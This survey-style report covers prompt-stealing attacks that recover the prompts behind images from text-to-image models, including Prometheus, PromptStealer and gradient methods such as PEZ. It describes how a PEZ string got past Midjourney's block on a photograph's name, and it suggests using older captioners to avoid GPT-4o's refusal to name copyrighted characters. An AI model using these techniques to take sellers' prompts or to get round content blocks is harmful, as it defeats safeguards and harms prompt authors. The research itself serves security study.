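# Recovering the prompt behind a generated image: search with a local proxy model

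## What is being recovered, and from what

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E, produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. Prompt inversion is the task of finding a text that makes such a model produce a given picture again. Researchers call this prompt stealing when the person who wrote the prompt, usually someone who sells it, wants to keep it secret.

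Methods of prompt inversion differ mostly in what they do with a guess. Some turn the image into text in a single pass and stop there. Others compute derivatives through a neural network and use them to adjust the text. A third group generates a new image from the guess, compares it with the original and keeps the changes to the text that bring the two closer. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this third approach. Its attack, Prometheus, generates trial images with an openly available model on the attacker's own machine. The paper appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

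### From a prompt and a seed to an image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models, which means that they work by removing noise. In training, the developers take an image x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The coefficient ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the mixture goes from a slightly grainy picture to almost pure static. A network learns to estimate the noise ε from the mixture, the step number and an encoding of the picture's caption.

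Generation starts from the static. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, write the whole procedure as one function:

I = D(M(PRNG(s), p))

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) expands the seed s, a single integer, into a block of Gaussian noise, and a text encoder turns the prompt p into vectors. The denoising network M starts from the noise and works through a fixed number of steps, often around fifty. At each step it estimates the remaining noise, and the text vectors influence that estimate through cross-attention, which links parts of the picture to parts of the text. The denoising takes place in a compressed "latent" space, where a picture of 512 by 512 pixels may take up a grid of 64 by 64. A decoder D then expands the latent grid into the image I.

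A widely used rule for the single step, DDIM, is worth writing out because it comes up again below. If ε̂ is the network's noise estimate at step t, DDIM first computes the clean image which that estimate implies, and then puts a smaller amount of the same noise back:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

When no randomness is added after generation starts, the prompt, the seed, the model's weights and a few settings completely determine the image.

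### Why nobody can simply run it backwards

Image generation is therefore an ordinary function, but it has no exact inverse that recovers the prompt, because one prompt gives many images and many prompts give nearly the same image. Researchers therefore need ways to measure closeness, and two recur throughout this literature.

CLIP is a neural network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts so that a picture and its description land near each other in a shared vector space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, so 1 means they point the same way. It can compare two images, or an image with a text, and it mostly reflects what a picture is about. (Stable Diffusion and many related models also use CLIP's text half as their text encoder.) LPIPS compares only images. It passes both through an image-recognition network and measures how much the internal activations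 differ. Its designers meant this distance to agree with human judgements of likeness, and a lower value means a closer match.

Mächtle and colleagues used both LPIPS and CLIP distance in an experiment on 1,000 prompts. For each prompt they made a reference image, a second image with the same seed but one style phrase changed, and a third with the same text but a different seed. The median LPIPS distance from the reference was about 0.4 after the phrase change and about 0.7 after the seed change. The median CLIP distance, which is one minus the similarity, was about 0.12 after the phrase change and 0.19 after the seed change. A new seed therefore changed the image more than a new phrase did, in both appearance (LPIPS) and meaning (CLIP). The experiment changed only one phrase per prompt, and a thorough rewrite would surely change the image more.

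The same experiment also shows that different prompts can produce almost the same picture. In one example that Mächtle and colleagues print, changing a phrase left an LPIPS distance of 0.14 and a CLIP distance of 0.01. A person who has only the picture cannot tell which of the two prompts its maker typed. In the extreme case, a word has no visible effect and cannot be recovered from the image.

Definitions of the task allow for this. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's goal as recovering either the original prompt or any prompt that leads to highly similar images. It therefore evaluates an attack on both the images and the words. The usual measure for the words is SBERT similarity. Sentence-BERT is a language model that maps a whole sentence to a vector, and the score is the cosine between the vectors of the recovered and original prompts, so two texts with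 the same meaning in different words can still score high. An attacker can use CLIP and LPIPS during the search, but computing SBERT similarity requires the original prompt, so only the researchers who grade the result afterwards can use it.

### Three problems that share the name "inversion"

In machine-learning security, the older use of "inversion" refers to the model inversion attack, which tries to recover training data. An attacker sends many queries to a trained model, collects its answers and confidence scores, and uses them to reconstruct something about the training examples, such as a face or a patient's attributes. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) describes similar risks for image generators, citing studies in which diffusion models reproduced individual training images, and membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given image was in the training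 set. The risk in these cases is to the training set, and the prompt hardly matters.

A second line of work recovers the starting noise of an image. A DDIM step is deterministic, so one can approximately reverse it. The method encodes the image into the latent space, uses the network to estimate the noise, and computes from that estimate the slightly noisier state that would have come before. Repeating the estimate and computation up to the last step gives noise from which the model regenerates something close to the image. People use the technique for editing because they can hold the noise fixed and change the prompt while keeping the layout. Mallick and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it returns a noise trajectory and no text.

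*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that separating the prompt from the noise is a mistake, because the noise encodes a picture's structure and a recovered prompt alone cannot reliably reproduce it. Its method, Dualin, first finds a readable prompt and then inverts the noise as well. The argument is right for anyone who wants a particular picture back, and the seed experiment above supports it. It has less force for someone who wants a prompt for making further pictures, since each new seed will bring a new layout anyway. The noise still matters to that person indirectly, because it disturbs every comparison between a trial image and the original, which is why Mächtle and colleagues recover the seed itself.

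This report covers the remaining problem of recovering the prompt. The recovered prompt has to be text that a person can read, edit and type into a model.

### Subject, modifiers and a market for both

Prompts that people write for these models tend to start with a subject, which describes what the picture shows, followed by modifiers, which govern style and detail. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example whose subject is "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest". Its modifiers include "diffuse lighting", "intricate", "concept art" and the names of two painters, John Collier and Albert Aublet.

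Shen and colleagues collected 61,467 prompts and their images from Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. They split each prompt at its commas, treating the first piece as the subject and the rest as modifiers. The average prompt had eleven modifiers and was 237 characters long, including 56 for the subject. When they removed the modifiers from a prompt for a treasure chest, Stable Diffusion drew a plain chest instead of a stylised, detailed one. About three quarters of the modifiers in a typical prompt belonged to a catch-all category that includes phrases like "highly detailed" and "8k", and another 14% were artists' names.

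Splitting prompts at commas is crude. "Artgerm and greg rutkowski and alphonse mucha" counts as a single modifier, with over 6,000 appearances, although each of the three names is also among the most frequent modifiers by itself. The total of 77,616 distinct modifiers therefore depends partly on where people put commas. How unevenly people use the modifiers matters more to an attacker than the total. Only 7,672 occur more than ten times, and a list of that size already covers most of what people type.

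Finding a good combination takes many attempts, and on a paid service each attempt costs money. Shen and colleagues mention that the designers of one software project spent about 30 dollars on DALL·E 2 to arrive at a logo. A trade in finished prompts grew out of this. On PromptBase, the best-known marketplace, sellers display sample images and buyers pay to see the prompts behind them. Shen and colleagues estimated that the top 50 sellers there sold about 45,000 prompts over nine months in 2022 for about 186,525 dollars, or roughly four dollars each. Some prompts cost more, such as one for neon portraits that Zhao and colleagues cite at 15 dollars. The sales figures come from a hand count of a market that had only just opened, so they are evidence that the trade existed but not a good guide to its present size.

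The business is vulnerable because sellers must show the image to attract buyers, and an attacker needs only that image to begin recovering the prompt.

Whether a prompt is property is less settled than the security papers imply. Shen and colleagues base the claim that prompts are property on the marketplaces' own terms of service and white papers, which assign the rights to the prompt's author. Prompt writers get little sympathy outside the trade. When Futurism reported on prompt writers who accuse others of plagiarism, it emphasized that the underlying models learned from artists' work without permission.

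### What the attacker has, and wants

In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can see the target image on display but would have to pay to see its prompt. The attacker may not be able to afford many trials on the victim model, the one that made the target image, because commercial services charge for each image. So the attacker uses a local proxy model, an openly available text-to-image model running on their own machine. Each query takes some computing time but has no fee, so Zhao and colleagues put the monetary cost of the search at zero.

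They describe this as the threat model of Shen and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim model itself and can also collect public prompts with their images. Li and colleagues keep the access to the victim model but rule out any large collection of captions or traded prompts. Mächtle and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the attacker knows exactly which model made the image, including its encoder and settings, and lacks only the prompt and the seed. Mallick and colleagues work from the image alone, without using a generator. Scores from these different settings are not directly comparable. The local proxy assumption best fits a seller who uses Midjourney or another closed service.

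Zhao and colleagues set two requirements for the prompt an attacker recovers. It should reproduce the look of the target image (functionality), and it should keep working when the attacker changes the subject (reusability). For example, a prompt recovered from a picture of Mickey Mouse should also produce Donald Duck in the same style. Buyers pay mostly for reusability. Shen and colleagues also tested for it, under the name "transferability", by taking a prompt recovered from a picture of a city and replacing the city with "village", "forest" and "mountain".

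Reproducing one picture and reusing its style can require different prompts. A prompt that lists every incidental detail of a picture may reproduce it well but add the same details to every other picture made with it. An attacker who has several images in the same style can try to separate the style from these details. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) treats extracting a general template from a set of pictures as a separate task from recovering the exact prompt behind one.

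Some people recover prompts for purposes that prompt sellers would not object to. Li and colleagues list data attribution, tracing a model's provenance and checking watermarks, and Liu and colleagues add safety audits of models. *EDITOR* (2025), which presents another inversion method, lists attribution and provenance as benefits and prompt stealing as the risk in its ethics statement, and warns that tracing the origin of data also raises privacy questions. The ambiguity described earlier affects these forensic uses. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) aptly defines the goal as a prompt that "could possibly have generated" the image. A prompt that reproduces an image is weak evidence that the image's maker typed it, though it may be useful as a description of what the model responds to.

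### PromptStealer, the first dedicated attack

The simplest way to get a prompt from a picture is to use a captioning model. It writes a description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the image and the words so far. Most of these papers use BLIP. Its captions are fluent but tend to be generic, because it learned from ordinary photographs with plain descriptions. They describe a celebrity as "a woman" and a terrier as "a dog", and they rarely mention style.

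Shen and colleagues built PromptStealer to close both gaps. They posted the work in 2023 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, together with a proposed defence. The attack consists of two trained networks, each of which processes the target image once.

The first is a subject generator. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP on the images in their Lexica collection, using the subjects of the matching prompts as target captions, so that it describes paintings and renderings in the more specific language that prompt writers use.

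The second network, the modifier detector, is a multi-label classifier, a kind of model ordinarily used to identify the objects in a photograph. Shen and colleagues replaced the object labels with the 7,672 modifiers that occur more than ten times in the collection. The network scores each modifier from 0 to 1, and the attack keeps those above 0.6. It then joins the subject and the chosen modifiers with commas to form the recovered prompt. Shen and colleagues used 80% of the collection for training and the rest for tests, in which PromptStealer outscored plain captioning.

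One prompt sold on a marketplace described an enchanted lighthouse in a violent storm, followed by a long string of modifiers that included "3d render", "colorful", "ink", "8k" and "pixar". PromptStealer returned "a lighthouse in the middle of a stormy sea", with the modifiers "highly detailed" and "pixar". The subject is right in substance and both modifiers are correct, but most of the others are missing.

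Much of the later work starts from the limits of this design. The modifier half of the answer can contain only phrases from the list of 7,672. Both networks were trained on Stable Diffusion images from one period, and Mächtle and colleagues object that this sort of classifier needs retraining whenever the generator changes. Shen and colleagues saw some of this themselves when they tested the attack on images from Midjourney and DALL·E 2. It still identified phrases such as "octane render" but could not accurately name the artists.

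Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection, that PromptStealer gets no feedback. It never generates an image from its recovered prompt to compare with the target, so if the classifier picks a modifier that pushes the image in the wrong direction, no later step can detect the error. CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that Shen and colleagues used as a baseline, does search, adding modifiers as long as the CLIP similarity between the text and the target image keeps rising, but it doesn't generate an image either.

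Shen and colleagues did try correcting a recovered prompt by hand. PromptStealer had described a portrait of a Havanese dog as a "maltese terrier dog", so they changed the breed, generated the image again, and got a much closer match.

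## Inversion by gradients, and where it breaks

When Shen and colleagues corrected the dog's breed, a person had to look at the picture and see which word was wrong. Gradient-based inversion instead computes the correction from the derivatives of an error. Two early methods, PEZ and PH2P, date from 2023 and target versions 2 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. They are old for this field, and newer papers use them mainly as baselines, but their limitations are still the main argument for search.

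### Soft and hard prompts

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. The text encoder then uses a lookup table E to replace each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers, so E has one row per vocabulary token. The encoder's later layers combine these embeddings into the text vectors that guide the denoising.

It is easy to compute how an error would change if one token's vector moved slightly in some direction. But the moved vector will almost never be a row of the embedding table, so no token corresponds to it. Researchers call a sequence of real tokens a hard prompt and a sequence of these free vectors a soft prompt, which nobody can read or type into Midjourney.

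Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, write the problem in a form that makes the obstacle visible. With G for the generator and I for the target image, it is:

minimise L(G(XE), I) over X, where every row of X has a single 1 and otherwise zeros

X has a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by E picks out the prompt's token embeddings. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply because it changes values in small steps, and X can hold only zeros and ones.

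Two simple workarounds perform badly. One is to fully optimise a soft prompt and then replace each vector with the nearest real embedding, which is called projection. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) cites earlier work on language models in which projection ruined prompts that had performed well. The other is to project after every step, but then the prompt can get stuck, because a step that falls short of the halfway point to the next embedding projects back to the token it started from.

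### PEZ sends the gradient through CLIP

The method that Wen and colleagues proposed, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt P and a hard prompt P′ side by side. Each step has three parts:

P′ = Proj_E(P)

g = ∇L(P′), the gradient of the loss at P′

P ← P − γ · g

The first line replaces each vector in P with the nearest row of E. The second computes the gradient at the hard prompt, which is real text. The third applies that gradient to the soft prompt, with step size γ. Updates too small to change a token therefore add up in P until one of its vectors has a new nearest row in E. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can take only two values.

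For images, the loss is one minus the CLIP similarity of the prompt and the target image:

L(P′) = 1 − cos(CLIP_text(P′), CLIP_image(I))

The gradient runs from this number back through CLIP's text encoder to the token embeddings, without involving the diffusion model. PEZ relies on Stable Diffusion and CLIP sharing a text encoder, so text that matches the picture under CLIP should also make the generator produce a similar image.

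Wen and colleagues ran 3,000 optimisation steps per image on 100 images from each of four collections. They generated pictures from the recovered prompts with Stable Diffusion 2 and scored them against the targets with a larger CLIP model not used in the optimisation. On images from Lexica, PEZ scored 0.711 with eight tokens. CLIP Interrogator scored 0.762 using a captioning model, a bank of more than 100,000 phrases and up to 77 tokens. When limited to eight tokens, it scored 0.532, well below PEZ.

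The same experiment included a soft prompt of eight vectors, optimised on CLIP without projection. It scored 0.554 on Lexica. On photographs and paintings from LAION, a collection of web images, it scored 0.408, compared with 0.697 for PEZ. The soft prompt had more freedom to lower the loss, and Stable Diffusion processed it with the same text encoder, yet it produced worse pictures. Forcing the prompt back to real tokens seems to prevent solutions that improve only the CLIP score.

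### PH2P sends it through the denoising network

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) replaced CLIP similarity with the diffusion model's own training loss. Its method, PH2P, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the prompt S instead. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024.

S* = argmin over S of the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, f(S))‖²

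The method encodes the target image into the latent space, mixes it with random noise ε to get xₜ, and has the network estimate that noise given the encoded prompt f(S). A prompt that fits the image should improve the estimate. The method never generates an image. It also doesn't need the target's unknown seed, because it averages over fresh noise samples.

The gradient travels further than in PEZ, back through the whole denoising network and then the text encoder, and it arrives small and noisy. To deal with this, Mahajan and colleagues looked at which steps the prompt makes a difference. For a picture made from the prompt "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney", they computed the loss with that prompt and with "Two dogs playing". The two losses were nearly the same up to about step 400, and the true prompt had a lower loss only at noisier steps. PH2P therefore samples only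 steps from 500 upward. It also keeps PEZ's delayed projection but replaces the usual optimiser, Adam, with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients.

Both choices improved the results. On 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, pictures made from PH2P's prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the targets, against 0.72 for PEZ. PH2P's score fell to 0.65 with Adam in place of L-BFGS, and to 0.72 with all the steps included.

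Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the noisy steps carry the meaning of a picture and the cleaner ones its fine detail. But the loss barely responds to the text at the cleaner steps. Phrases like "intricate" or "8k" may therefore have little effect on this loss, which would make such modifiers hard to steal. The main tests used ordinary photographs, so they could not show whether this happens.

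PH2P's output is more on topic than PEZ's, but it is still not fluent prose. For one image, PH2P returned "toby enjoying rough navigate surfing surf wave implications", while PEZ produced a prompt that began with "rts disability featured" and ended with "otw waves".

### EDITOR sends it through a whole generation

*EDITOR* (2025) is the most recent of the three designs, and it avoids projection altogether. It starts from a caption by BLIP, passes it through the text encoder, and treats the encoder's output c as the thing to optimise. PEZ and PH2P change the vectors that go into the encoder, whereas EDITOR changes what comes out. With a fixed block of noise n, the denoising network M and the decoder D, it solves:

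c* = argmin over c of the mean squared pixel error between D(M(n, c)) and I

Here the method generates an image at every iteration, using only five denoising steps to save time. The gradient travels back from the pixels through the decoder and all five steps to c. After 1,000 iterations, a separate network turns c* into words. *EDITOR* trains this embedding-to-text model on 8.84 million passages paired with their encodings. One model writes a draft, and a second encodes the draft, compares the encoding with c* and revises the draft. The final text is the candidate whose encoding is closest to c*.

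The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 images from each of four collections: COCO, LAION, Flickr30k, and DiffusionDB, which contains real users' prompts and the images generated from them. The comparison included PRISM, a search method in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) repeatedly compares the image generated from a prompt with the target and revises the prompt. The table gives the CLIP similarity between regenerated and target images, and then perplexity on COCO. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so ordinary English scores low.

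| Method | COCO | LAION | Flickr30k | DiffusionDB | Perplexity (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 8,838 |
| PH2P | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 11,079 |
| PRISM | 0.759 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.822 | 222 |
| EDITOR | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 81 |

EDITOR also had the lowest LPIPS distance on all four collections. Its prompts are real sentences, but they are not always accurate. For "A slice of pie on top of a white plate near a fork", EDITOR returned "there's a piece of cake on a plate with a fork".

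Much of this depends on starting from a caption. When EDITOR started from random vectors, CLIP similarity on a subset of the Flickr images fell from 0.784 to 0.658, below the 0.720 that unedited BLIP captions scored on the Flickr images. Gradient optimization improves a good first guess but does not seem able to find one from a random start.

Of the four collections, only DiffusionDB resembles a prompt marketplace, and it is also the only one where PRISM had the higher CLIP similarity. The embedding-to-text model may be part of the reason. It was trained on ordinary text from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension corpus, with a limit of 32 tokens, so its training included few lists of styles and painters. Such modifiers make up most of a typical prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection.

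### Projection error and unreadable strings

The usual explanation for the failures of PEZ and PH2P is that projection discards what the optimiser found. *EDITOR* reports that the cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and its nearest vocabulary entry often falls to 0.167, an angle of about 80 degrees. *EDITOR*'s own conversion to text keeps the similarity at 0.737. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the optimised vectors lie in regions with no valid tokens.

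The two cosines measure slightly different things, because PEZ and PH2P project at the encoder's input while EDITOR decodes from its output. PEZ also uses its soft prompt only to accumulate gradients and computes every loss on real tokens, so a large gap between the soft prompt and the real tokens does not by itself mean that anything valuable was lost.

The gap does cause instability, because PEZ computes each gradient at one point and applies it at another. Williams and colleagues saw this when they followed the optimisation over 3,000 steps. The average prompt was poor, but quality peaked sharply at some steps, and the method depended on saving the best prompt it found.

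Readability suffers for a more basic reason: nothing in the loss of PEZ or PH2P rewards grammar. Starting from a sensible text does not help much. When *EDITOR* initialised both methods with a BLIP caption, PEZ's perplexity fell from 15,663 to 2,953 and PH2P's from 9,164 to 7,350, which is still far from ordinary English, and the pictures hardly improved. The optimiser had gradually replaced the caption's words with whatever tokens lowered the loss.

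### A high CLIP score and the wrong picture

The third failure is overfitting to the encoder that supplies the loss. Wen and colleagues noticed it when they varied prompt length. Longer prompts always lowered the CLIP loss, but the images from Stable Diffusion stopped improving, and prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best results.

Williams and colleagues drew 100 prompts from DiffusionDB and made ten images from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used seven methods to recover a prompt from each image, then generated two new images from every recovered prompt. Besides PEZ, PRISM and the captioning model BLIP-2, they tested methods from research on jailbreaking language models. GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of 512 of them and keeps the best. Random search does the same without the gradient. AutoDAN builds the prompt one token at a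 time, and they ran it with and without a term that rewards natural language.

All the optimisers found prompts with higher CLIP similarity to the target than those from BLIP-2 or PRISM, and higher even than the original prompts, so the original prompt does not maximise CLIP similarity. The ranking changed when Williams and colleagues compared the images regenerated from the prompts. They used KID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images, which was about zero for the original prompts. PRISM came closest at 0.0385, followed by PEZ at 0.0482 and BLIP-2 at 0.0489. GCG, one of the best at raising CLIP similarity, did no better on images than random search. In similarity of wording to the original prompts, PRISM scored 0.440, BLIP-2 0.397 and PEZ 0.346.

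The study supports the claim that a high CLIP similarity between prompt and image is a poor guide to the picture the prompt will produce, as Williams and colleagues say outright. But the evidence is the rankings of seven methods, which is weaker than an image-by-image correlation. The mismatch is also only partial. AutoDAN with its language term was among the best on the CLIP score and also made pictures closer to those of the captioning model. PEZ was level with BLIP-2 on images, since the 0.0007 difference between them means little with so few pictures per prompt.

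One of their examples shows this kind of overfitting. The original prompt described a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. GCG's version included the token "criticalrole", after a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. CLIP apparently associates the token with goblins and similar creatures, so it can replace several words. GCG's string also contained "goog", which has nothing to do with the picture. BLIP-2's caption described a green troll in a tree with leaves on its head. It gets the species wrong but could be typed into any generator.

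The near-tie between GCG and random search is odd, and Williams and colleagues leave it as an open question. Both methods made most of their progress within about 25 steps. Trying a candidate with CLIP takes very little compute, so 512 random swaps per step may be enough.

PH2P does not use CLIP similarity, but its prompts can also fit the wrong model. In 2026 Mallick and colleagues rendered PH2P's prompts with two newer generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and measured likeness to the target with DINO, an image network trained without captions. On COCO with FLUX.1-dev, PH2P scored 0.033, while plain BLIP captions scored 0.426. A score that close to zero means the new picture has almost nothing in common with the target, which is hard to reconcile with PH2P's second place on COCO in the tests of *EDITOR*. Prompts fitted to an older model may fail on text encoders of a different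 design. But a result this extreme could also come from the way the method was run, so the test is worth repeating.

### Gradients and search, side by side

Prometheus, the search-based attack by Zhao and colleagues, uses none of these derivatives. The table sets it beside the three gradient methods.

| | PEZ | PH2P | EDITOR | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of CLIP | Weights of a diffusion model | Weights of a diffusion model | Images from any generator |
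| Signal | Match between text and target | Error in estimating noise added to the target | Pixel error of a generated image | Likeness of a generated image |
| Space searched | All strings of tokens | All strings of tokens | Encoder outputs, then text | A caption plus listed phrases |
| Readability | Poor | Poor | Good | Good, since people wrote the phrases or a captioning model did |
| Cost per trial | One pass through CLIP and back | One denoising step and back | Five denoising steps and back | At least one full image |

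An attacker can use gradient methods without access to the victim model's weights by taking the gradient on another model. Zhao and colleagues object that methods which optimise tokens typically need white-box access to the generator, meaning its weights and derivatives, and that closed services do not give it. But PEZ needs only CLIP, which anyone can download. PH2P and EDITOR can run on Stable Diffusion and produce text for use elsewhere, which is how Prometheus uses its local proxy model. *EDITOR* shows examples of prompts optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then rendered by DALL·E 3 and Ideogram 2.0. Wen and colleagues likewise typed a string from PEZ into Midjourney and got a close likeness of a famous photograph whose usual name the service had blocked.

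Search still has a smaller advantage here. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian et al., 2026) points out that search needs only the finished images. An attacker who is willing to pay can therefore run it directly on a closed model, which no gradient method can do.

The feedback a method optimizes matters more than whether it has access to gradients. PEZ optimizes a score that, on the evidence of Williams and colleagues, is a poor predictor of the generated image, while Prometheus scores the image itself. Zhao and colleagues go further and say that none of the earlier methods use feedback from a generator. This is right for PEZ and captioning but too strict for PH2P, whose loss comes from the diffusion model even though it never generates a complete image. EDITOR, which their comparison leaves out, generates an image at every iteration. A gradient method can therefore use the same kind of feedback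 as a search, provided the attacker has the compute to backpropagate through the whole generation process.

Gradient methods have a partial advantage in compute. PEZ generates no images, and Williams and colleagues found it faster than every other method they tried except BLIP-2. They also calculated that GCG would need at least 512 images per step if it judged its candidates by generating images. A search that does judge generated images has to use far fewer trials. Buchnick and colleagues limit theirs to 60 prompts in total.

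Zhao and colleagues argue that an incoherent prompt is hard to reuse. In a string like GCG's goblin, for instance, it is hard to tell which tokens to swap for a new subject. Wen and colleagues partly got around this by running PEZ on several images in one style and adding the resulting string to a phrase such as "the streets of Paris in the style of". The style does carry over in the few examples they chose to print. But Liu and colleagues say that readable prompts from gradient-free methods often miss fine visual detail.

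### Fifty thousand to the power of forty

Zhao and colleagues also argue that PH2P would have to consider every possible combination of words, which is computationally infeasible. A prompt of 40 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

The count is correct, but it only determines how long it would take to try every combination, and no method discussed here does that. At each step, a gradient method computes a single gradient, which gives a direction for all 40 positions at once, and then finds the nearest embedding for each position. Finding them takes at most 40 × 50,000 = 2 million vector comparisons, a small job for a graphics processor. PEZ stops after 3,000 such steps.

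The same argument would also rule out Prometheus, because there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose eleven modifiers from the 7,672 on Shen and colleagues' list, far too many to try. Prometheus is still feasible because it adds phrases one at a time and never considers most of the combinations. To show that PH2P is infeasible, one would have to show that its gradients do not guide the search to useful prompts. Zhao and colleagues also make a claim of this kind, which does not depend on the number of possible prompts. They say that the method tends to settle in local optima made of nonsensical words, and the strings printed in the PH2P paper give this some support.

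The complaint about searching the whole vocabulary is still partly right. Most strings of tokens are useless as prompts, and a method that can reach all of them will often end up with a useless one. A good list of candidates helps a gradient method as well as a search. When Wen and colleagues restricted PEZ to projecting only onto tokens from CLIP Interrogator's bank of phrases, its score rose from 0.711 to 0.740 on Lexica and from 0.602 to 0.629 on portraits of celebrities.

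## Making and ranking the list of candidate phrases

Prometheus takes the idea of a phrase bank further than PEZ did and works only with whole phrases. It collects them, ranks them by how promising they seem, and passes the best to a search that tests each one by generating an image.

Phrases suit such a search better than single tokens because every test requires generating an image. A token is often only part of a word, and adding it may not visibly change the image until the rest of the word is added. For example, adding "hyper realism" to a prompt can change the picture at once, while adding "hyper" may not. A search that added single tokens would generate many images to test fragments that have no measurable effect. But a search that adds phrases can find only those on its list.

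Part of that list is fixed. Zhao and colleagues take their static modifiers, mostly style phrases, from the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. CLIP Interrogator has a much longer and broader list. Udo and Koshinaka (2023), in *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See*, note that it includes objects ("motorcycle") as well as styles ("photo-realistic") and artists ("greg rutkowski").

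Udo and Koshinaka ran the tool on photographs of disasters. For an earthquake, it chose "earthquake" and "collapsed building", but also "akira movie style" and "videogame still". A classifier given only the tool's output still identified the type of disaster correctly 85% of the time, compared with 71% for plain BLIP captions and 76% for the best classifier given the photographs themselves. A long fixed list can therefore capture much of the ordinary content, but it is weaker on details peculiar to one picture, such as a minor character or an odd arrangement of objects.

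### Four hundred captions of one picture

Dynamic modifiers are meant to fill that gap. Zhao and colleagues define them as details of the subject, such as its identity or colour, and the layout of the scene. Prometheus gets them by having BLIP describe the target image up to 400 times.

Repetition would be pointless if BLIP always chose the likeliest next token, so Prometheus samples at a high temperature. If zᵢ is the score that BLIP gives to token i, its probability at temperature T is:

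pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher T flattens the probabilities. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at T = 1 is only 10 times as likely at T = 2, so unusual words appear more often.

Captions vary a lot even under milder sampling. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) includes BLIP captions generated with different random seeds, with each token sampled from the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. In one group, the first caption describes men walking on a dirt ground and the second describes soldiers in uniform with weapons. Only the third mentions "a vehicle with missiles", which officials and soldiers are looking at, so an attacker with only the first caption would miss the missiles.

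Prometheus then runs every caption through spaCy, an open-source program that labels each word's part of speech and builds a tree showing which words depend on which. Prometheus adds noun phrases such as "red car" to the list as subject detail. For position, it finds each preposition and gathers the words that depend on it. In "during a sunset", it starts at "during", follows the tree to "sunset" and then to "a", and joins the three words into a phrase. As this example shows, the position category also includes phrases about time. The two categories overlap because a prepositional phrase usually contains a noun phrase.

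Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an image of Black Panther, the Marvel superhero. The original prompt has him leaping across the rooftops of a busy city, "with skyscrapers and streets below, during a sunset". BLIP's caption is "A hero in all black costume flying over a city", which a text-to-image model could easily draw as Batman. Adding the noun phrase "Black Panther" identifies the hero, and adding the two prepositional phrases restores the view from above and the evening light.

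Real output is likely to be messier than this example, where both position phrases match the original word for word. In the experiments, one target prompt was "Two Mickey Mice are talking in a concert hall; sculpture, hyperrealistic". Prometheus started from a caption with two Mickey Mice talking on stage and added "orchestra", "pack auditorium", "Mickey Mouse statue", "auditorium" and "hyper realism". The words "concert hall" never appear, but the additions come close in meaning. The result is partly due to the starting caption. When Zhao and colleagues ran BLIP by itself on the same picture as a baseline, it wrote "Two figurines are positioned to Mickey Mouse", which would be a much worse starting point.

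Whether a name like "Black Panther" appears depends on the captioning model. Zhao and colleagues use a BLIP model fine-tuned on COCO, and fine-tuning can make captions more generic. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) gives an example in which BLIP-2's caption for a product photograph included the Samsung Galaxy S10e, while the caption from a fine-tuned version of the same model was "wireless charging case and remote control, both packaged in the box". Specific names can be wrong, though, and another captioning model without fine-tuning produced different phone names for the same picture. A high temperature makes both rare names and mistakes more likely.

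A newer and larger vision-language model would probably recognize more in an image than BLIP, but it may refuse to name it. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as another baseline, and it described the Mickey Mouse picture as "two cartoon characters resembling anthropomorphic mice". They attribute this to training that keeps such models away from copyrighted characters. An attacker may therefore prefer an older captioning model without such training.

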